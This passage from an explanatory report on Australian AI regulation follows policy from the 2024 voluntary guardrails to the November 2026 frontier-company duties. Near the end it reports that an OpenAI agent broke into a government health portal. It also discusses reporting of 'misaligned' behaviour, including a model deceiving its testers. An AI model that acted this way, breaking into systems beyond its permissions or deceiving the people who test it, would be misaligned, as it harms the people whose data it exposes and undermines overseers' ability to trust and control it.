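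The standard was meant to affect developers through contracts. Its guardrails come with procurement advice. Under guardrail 4, for example, a buyer should agree with its supplier on who will monitor the system. A supplier that signs such a contract then has a legal duty to meet its terms. This is a clever way to give voluntary advice some force, but it depends on the buyer's bargaining power, and a small firm buying a chatbot from a multinational usually has to accept the seller's terms.

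The Standard also helped organisations prepare for the proposed law. It advised them to keep records that they could use in future conformity assessments, but this became a much weaker reason to keep them when the government later shelved the mandatory guardrails.

Another fictional case shows the use of the voluntary standard's tenth guardrail, on stakeholders, which can look vague beside conformity assessment. A retailer with about 300 customers a day considers facial recognition that is 99% accurate, which means about three mistaken identifications a day. Staff ask whether it is equally accurate for everyone. The vendor's system turns out to be 95% accurate for some racial groups, an error rate five times as high, and the retailer drops the idea.

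The Standard's fullest example is NewCo, an invented company with 50 employees and annual turnover of $3.5 million. It expects to sell over 10,000 units of a new product in the first month, helped by early-bird discounts. The head of sales wants a chatbot to answer routine questions about deliveries, returns and discount codes.

In the version without the guardrails, she finds an off-the-shelf chatbot online and launches it within a week. It asks customers for personal details, including gender, and offers discounts above the agreed rate, but only to people who say they are male. Customer service staff know nothing about these offers and refuse to honour them. After a Reddit thread goes viral, thousands of people complain, satisfaction scores fall, and NewCo may have breached consumer, privacy and discrimination law.

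In the other version, NewCo first commits to rules on data and security (guardrail 3). The head of sales takes training and accepts responsibility for choosing and monitoring the system (guardrail 1). She asks staff and outsiders what harm it might do (guardrail 10). She tests it with a planned discount, and the system fails the agreed measure of fairness (guardrail 4). After a risk assessment, she decides only staff should use it for now (guardrail 2). They use it to find company documents and answer customers faster, and satisfaction rises.

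The example makes a persuasive case for testing, which costs far less than a scandal. But the test conveniently covers exactly what goes wrong, and the example omits the time and money the precautions would take. NewCo also never gets the customer chatbot it wanted. A shop's chatbot would probably not have been a high-risk use under the proposed law, so the Standard covered cases that the law would have left mostly to the developer of the underlying model.

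### What organisations believed and what they did

The best evidence of what organisations were doing comes from the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024*, an online survey by the research firm Fifth Quadrant that the National AI Centre sponsored. In March and April 2024, before the Standard came out, Fifth Quadrant surveyed 413 people who make decisions about AI strategy, in organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. Organisations earned two points for each of 38 responsible practices they had adopted and one for each they planned. After weighting, the average score was 44 out of 100.

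On average, 78% of respondents agreed with eight favourable statements about their AI, but only 29% had adopted the practices that Fifth Quadrant matched to those statements. For example, 73% said they had a timely process for challenging AI decisions, while 30% had set up a way to put things right when AI harmed a member of the public.

Husic said in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but that this was correct in only 29% of cases. The survey doesn't show this, because the 29% is an average across eight practices, not the share of confident firms that were right, and nobody inspected the firms' systems. Fifth Quadrant also matched claims to practices loosely. For example, it compared a claim that systems were "human centered" with having assessed human rights risks, and a company could do one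 without the other. Still, imperfect matching is unlikely to explain all of the 49-point gap.

The next survey, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), covered 418 respondents in April and May 2025. It matched 45 practices to the Standard's guardrails. The average score was 43, and about a third of respondents said their organisation had the Standard in place. The table compares the share of respondents who rated their performance at 8 or more out of 10 with the share who had adopted a related practice.

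| Guardrail | Highly confident | Had adopted a related practice |
|---|---|---|
| 4, testing | 54% | 34% tested regularly and rigorously |
| 4, monitoring | 56% | 31% had ongoing audits |
| 5, human oversight | 58% | 23% had specific oversight and control measures |
| 6, disclosure | 54% | 41% told stakeholders about AI use |
| 7, challenges | 57% | 30% had a way to put harm right |
| 8, supply chain | Not asked | 21% had assessed a vendor's performance claims |
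| 9, records | 52% | 49% kept full development documentation |

The gap for human oversight appears to be the largest, at 35 points, but its size depends on which practice Fifth Quadrant chose. In the same survey, 37% of respondents had a mechanism for people to intervene in AI decisions. Using that practice, which is closer to the wording of guardrail 5, reduces the gap to 21 points.

The supply chain figure is more worrying because the Standard relied on buyers to hold AI vendors to account. About two-thirds of organisations used AI from outside vendors, but only about one in five had assessed a vendor's claims.

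This evidence does not show that the Standard improved practice. The average barely changed, and the two surveys did not count the same practices. The most advanced organisations had adopted the Standard at nearly three times the rate of the least advanced, but organisations that are already careful are more likely to adopt a standard. The sample excluded businesses with fewer than 20 employees.

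### From ten guardrails to six practices

Organisations with 1,000 or more employees scored 47 in 2025, compared with 40 for those with 20 to 99. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) concluded that smaller firms needed alternative ways to apply the Standard. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Supporting safer AI adoption* reported that businesses had also asked for simpler advice they could act on.

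The replacement, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), came out on 21 October 2025, 13 months after the Standard. Its six practices are:

1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

Accountability, risk management, testing and human control kept their own headings. Transparency comes under the fourth practice, and stakeholders' rights and fair treatment come under the second. Data governance, complaints, supply chain information and record-keeping lost their separate headings, although the centre supplies a template for a register of AI systems, which covers part of guardrail 9. The centre also dropped the numbering that matched the proposed law, so a firm could no longer prepare for nine of the ten proposed duties by working through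 the voluntary list.

The guidance added the advice for developers that the Standard had postponed, and the National AI Centre marked which actions suit developers and which suit deployers. It comes in a short version for beginners and a technical one for organisations that already use AI widely. *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), by the law firm Allens, describes the guidance as both an update to the Standard and a replacement for it. Although the guidance has fewer headings than the Standard, Fifth Quadrant's *AI Governance* calls it more prescriptive, with more emphasis on reviewing systems once they are live, an area where Fifth Quadrant's survey had found weak controls.

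The National AI Centre renamed the guides again, to *Essential AI practices*, after it opened a new website, AI.gov.au, which *A new front door for AI in Australia* (Hickin, 2026) introduced on 7 May 2026. In July 2026 the beginners' version on the site still had its October 2025 date and the same six practices. The page also offers guidance on when and how to tell people that AI has created or altered content, the subject of guardrail 6. All of it is still voluntary, and the legal obligations the centre describes come from existing law, such as a company director's duty under the Corporations Act to act with care and diligence.

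## How much of the 2024 programme became law?

By early December 2026, Parliament had enacted two measures from 2024 affecting AI: a criminal offence for sharing sexual deepfakes, and a privacy rule on automated decisions that starts on 10 December. It had not enacted the ten proposed guardrails, which the government shelved in December 2025. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal, the government announced a narrower set of duties for frontier AI companies.

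### The law on sexual deepfakes

Federal law already punished people who shared private sexual material online. But according to the Parliament of Australia's committee report on the deepfake bill, the old offences applied only where the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy. That test works badly for a deepfake, which, unlike a leaked photograph, does not expose a real private moment. Prosecutors also had to show that the sender had used a phone or internet service to menace, harass or cause offence.

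Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus introduced a bill to fix this on 5 June 2024. Dreyfus (2024), in *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024*, told Parliament that it would strengthen existing offences and create new ones. Parliament passed it in August and it took effect on 3 September. The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* replaced the old tests with one about consent. A person now commits an offence if:

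- they use a phone or internet service to transmit material of someone else
- that person is, or appears to be, at least 18 (separate child abuse offences cover anyone younger)
- the material shows, or appears to show, the person in a sexual pose or activity, their sexual organs or anal region, or a woman's breasts
- the sender knows that the person does not consent to the transmission, or is reckless about it.

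Recklessness includes giving no thought to consent, so someone who forwards a video without considering whether its subject agreed can be guilty. Transmitting material includes publishing it, advertising it and making it available.

The Act applies whether the material is real or fake, so prosecutors can secure a conviction for sharing an image without proving that it is a deepfake. This helps them because deepfakes were becoming "almost impossible to detect", according to the government's explanatory memorandum, quoted in LSJ's *Deepfake sexual material bill introduced* (2024). However, the consent test requires prosecutors to prove that the victim did not agree, and they may need the victim's evidence to do so.

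The maximum penalty is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material, or if courts had already made at least three civil penalty orders against the sender under the Online Safety Act for posting intimate images or ignoring removal notices. The old offences also carried six and seven years, so Parliament mostly widened the law rather than increasing the penalties.

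There are exceptions for law enforcement, court proceedings, and genuine medical or scientific purposes. The broadest exception is for material that a reasonable person would consider acceptable to send, given its content, the relationship between the people involved and the effect on privacy. A defendant has to point to some evidence for an exception before the prosecution must disprove it. A satirist who shared a crude fake of a politician would have to rely on the reasonable-person exception, and might not succeed.

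The Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it. Creating the image increases the maximum penalty only if the same person also sends it. The Act also puts no duty on the companies that supply the software. It applies only after harm has occurred, an approach that the interim response had called inadequate on its own. The government has since promised to restrict access to "nudify" tools through app stores and search engines, which would at least apply before anyone shares an image.

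### The rule on automated decisions

One rule in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 takes effect on 10 December 2026, two years after the Act became law. Organisations that the Privacy Act covers must then say in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions they make substantially by automated means, if those decisions affect people's rights or interests, and which kinds of personal information they use for those decisions.

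This is the closest enacted law comes to guardrail 6, on telling people about AI, but it requires much less. A job applicant could learn from an employer's privacy policy that software scores applications. The employer would not have to tell applicants that software had scored their own application, or explain a low score. A 2022 review of the Privacy Act proposed a right to request such an explanation. The government was still considering that proposal in March 2026.

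### The Senate committee's call for an AI Act

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. The committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) came out in November, two months after the proposals paper, with 13 recommendations. In the first three, the committee answered questions the department had left open.

Recommendation 1 was for the third of the department's legal options, a dedicated Act covering high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. Under recommendation 2, the Act would define high-risk uses by principles and add a non-exhaustive list of specific uses. This was a sensible compromise between the two methods debated in the submissions.

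Recommendation 3 was to explicitly include general-purpose models, such as large language models, in the list. This is harder to defend as drafted, because a model is not a use. Read literally, it would make every general-purpose model high-risk, without the computing-power threshold the department had considered.

The other ten recommendations fall into four groups:

- **Work (5 to 7).** Treat AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, apply work health and safety law to the risks of AI, and consult workers and employers on further rules.
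- **Creative work (8 to 10).** Keep consulting creators about what the committee called the "unprecedented theft" of their work, make developers disclose and pay for the copyrighted works they train on, and find a way to pay creators when companies sell AI output based on their work.
- **Automated decisions (11 and 12).** Create the right to an explanation from the Privacy Act review, and a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services, with a body to monitor them. The royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients, had already recommended the framework and the monitoring body.
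- **Capability and infrastructure (4 and 13).** Give more support to Australian AI, and coordinate the growth of data centres.

The two Coalition senators on the committee, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed with much of this in their *Dissenting report*. They wanted an AI Act only as a last resort, for gaps that the government could not close by amending existing laws. They expected an Act to hold back businesses at a time when productivity was barely growing. They also thought a list of uses would be redundant if the principles were good enough, but this overlooks the certainty that a list gives companies.

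McGrath and Reynolds rejected recommendation 5 outright, arguing that not every use of AI by people at work is high-risk. That is true, but the committee had referred to AI that affects workers' rights, which is a much smaller category. McGrath and Reynolds supported applying safety law to AI at work if the risks were real, but did not accept a submission that monitoring keystrokes and emails is dehumanising. They backed payment for creators and coordination on data centres, and reserved their position on automated decisions.

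In their dissent, they called the government's "complete inaction" a disgrace, even though they opposed most of the proposed new rules. By November 2024, the government had published a standard and a detailed proposal, and Parliament had passed the deepfake law, so the charge of complete inaction was wrong.

The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock each added four recommendations. Judging by how the government later grouped them, the Greens' recommendations concerned infrastructure and AI capability, work, copyright and automated decisions. Two of Pocock's were about safety and regulation, one was about elections and one was about copyright.

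The Australian Government (2026) did not reply until March 2026. It answered by theme rather than by recommendation, so it never said whether it accepted or rejected a dedicated AI Act. The reply lists the first three recommendations under a heading on safety, where the government states that established laws will "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, which in practice meant rejecting the Act. The reply was clearer on Robodebt, where the government had accepted the royal commission's recommendations and was drafting the framework, and on copyright, where it had ruled out an exception that would let companies train AI on creators' work without permission.

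In an earlier interim report, the committee had also asked for rules on political deepfakes. The government introduced a bill in 2024 that would have required labels on digitally altered election material, but Parliament did not pass it before the 2025 election. An official taskforce later concluded that AI had not interfered with the running of that election and was unlikely to have affected public trust in the result.

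### How the government shelved the guardrails

After Labor won the May 2025 election, Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. In August the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause work on mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps. The Commission thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort, as McGrath and Reynolds had argued in opposition.

The foreign laws that the department had drawn on were also in trouble:

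| Model for the 2024 proposal | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025, before becoming law |
| President Biden's executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving most duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 |

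This weakened the case for the guardrails on high-risk uses, which had been attractive partly because Australian companies would face similar rules at home and abroad. It weakened the case for rules on general-purpose models much less, because the EU's rules on those models were in force and the companies that make the largest models already had to comply with them.

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan has three goals: to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. For the third goal, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* proposed relying on existing laws and adding "targeted laws where needed" as harms emerge. The department argued that this would let the government respond quickly and keep the rules in proportion to the risk. The AI Safety Institute would help regulators find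 gaps in existing laws.

This approach has some merit, because a targeted amendment can pass faster than a law for the whole economy. The deepfake Act took about three months from introduction to assent. But waiting for harms to emerge is nearly the opposite of what the same government argued in January 2024, when it said some harms in high-risk settings cannot be undone. The government did not explain what had changed. Developers of CV scanners would also remain outside many of the laws that bind the employers who use them.

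Husic, by then a backbencher, continued to argue for a dedicated Act. Since 2024, unions had wanted legislated protections and a regulator to enforce them.

### From data centres to frontier models

The policy changed again on 15 July 2026, when Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI in a speech in Sydney. The law firm White & Case titled its note on the speech *Australian AI Update: Australia changes course* (2026), which fairly describes the shift from voluntary expectations to law. Most of the new law, however, was to cover data centres. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, large centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their demand when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. The government also promised that companies would not be able to train AI on Australian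 creative work without the artist's control. It set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to carry out the plan.

Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that the office had no statutory powers and would not deliver the protections people wanted, SBS reported, while Opposition Leader Angus Taylor expected it to add bureaucracy and slow the use of AI. A week later, ministers issued the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which included a digital duty of care for online services, a second round of privacy reform, workplace safety, and action on surveillance pricing, where sellers use personal data to set each customer's price. IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* questioned whether the list amounted to a coherent plan. The list contained no preventative duties for developers of frontier models.

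That gap became hard to ignore in September, when the government learned of the June breach of its health portal, which was linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Albanese described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government commissioned a rapid review of its arrangements for such incidents, and that on 10 November it published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The government did not release the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

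On the same day, Albanese announced six duties for frontier companies (So, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026). Four of them overlap substantially with the guardrails the department proposed for general-purpose models in 2024.

| Duty announced in November 2026 | Closest proposal in 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Guardrail 3, protect data and systems | Little difference in aim |
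| Identify and reduce major risks | Guardrails 2 and 4, manage foreseeable risks and test for dangerous capabilities | The 2024 version was more specific about testing |
| Tell the government about cybersecurity incidents | None: deployers would have told the developer | New |
| Allow independent assessment of models | Guardrail 10, conformity assessment | A developer could have assessed itself under the 2024 version |
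| Publish and maintain a safety and security framework | Guardrail 1, publish an accountability process | The framework also covers risk management |
| Adapt to new standards and rules | Periodic reassessment under guardrail 10 | Vaguer than the 2024 version |

The duty to report incidents is the clearest improvement. Had it applied in June, OpenAI could not lawfully have waited three months to report. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reports of both cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, meaning an AI system acting against what its developer or user intended. In So's account, Albanese's list mentions only cybersecurity. A model that deceived its testers without breaking into anything might therefore go unreported, even though ministers in Seoul had named that kind of deception as a severe risk.

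Independent assessment would also be stronger than under the 2024 proposal. Officials said that the AI Safety Institute would do the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would finally give the institute a way to access companies' models, because companies would have a duty to cooperate and a separate regulator would enforce it. It is unclear whether the institute has enough skilled people. The Australian Computer Society asked the government to set requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents, and its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where those people would come from.

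The new duties cover far fewer companies than the guardrails would have. The New Indian Express reported that they apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. They do not cover deployers or high-risk uses, and they include nothing on human oversight, labels for AI content or complaints. A bank that used a biased system to refuse loans would have no new duties, and neither would the company that built the system unless it was a frontier developer.

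The Australian Council of Trade Unions nevertheless welcomed the plan in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. It also pointed to Qantas, which announced 850 job cuts that day as it expanded its use of AI. The six duties would not address such cuts, because they concern the safety of models, not how employers use them.

OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia attracted frontier model training. She described copyright licensing as the main obstacle. Training models in Australia would make inspections easier, but the government can also regulate models trained overseas by making compliance a condition of selling in Australia, as it does with imported cars and medicines.

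The review also recommended that agencies consider criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the rules, and it suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit this offence if it developed a model that did something harmful and had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The proposal addresses a gap in criminal law, which usually depends on what a person knew or intended, whereas an agent may do something that no employee intended. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution. When a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly.

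As of early December 2026, the six duties, the penalties and the new offences were still proposals. The regulator did not exist, although some reports described it as already established. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it would come with the legislation. The government had not published a bill, so there was no legal definition of a frontier company, no deadline for reporting an incident and no figure for the fines. In his July statement, Albanese gave early 2027 as the expected date for legislating the standards.
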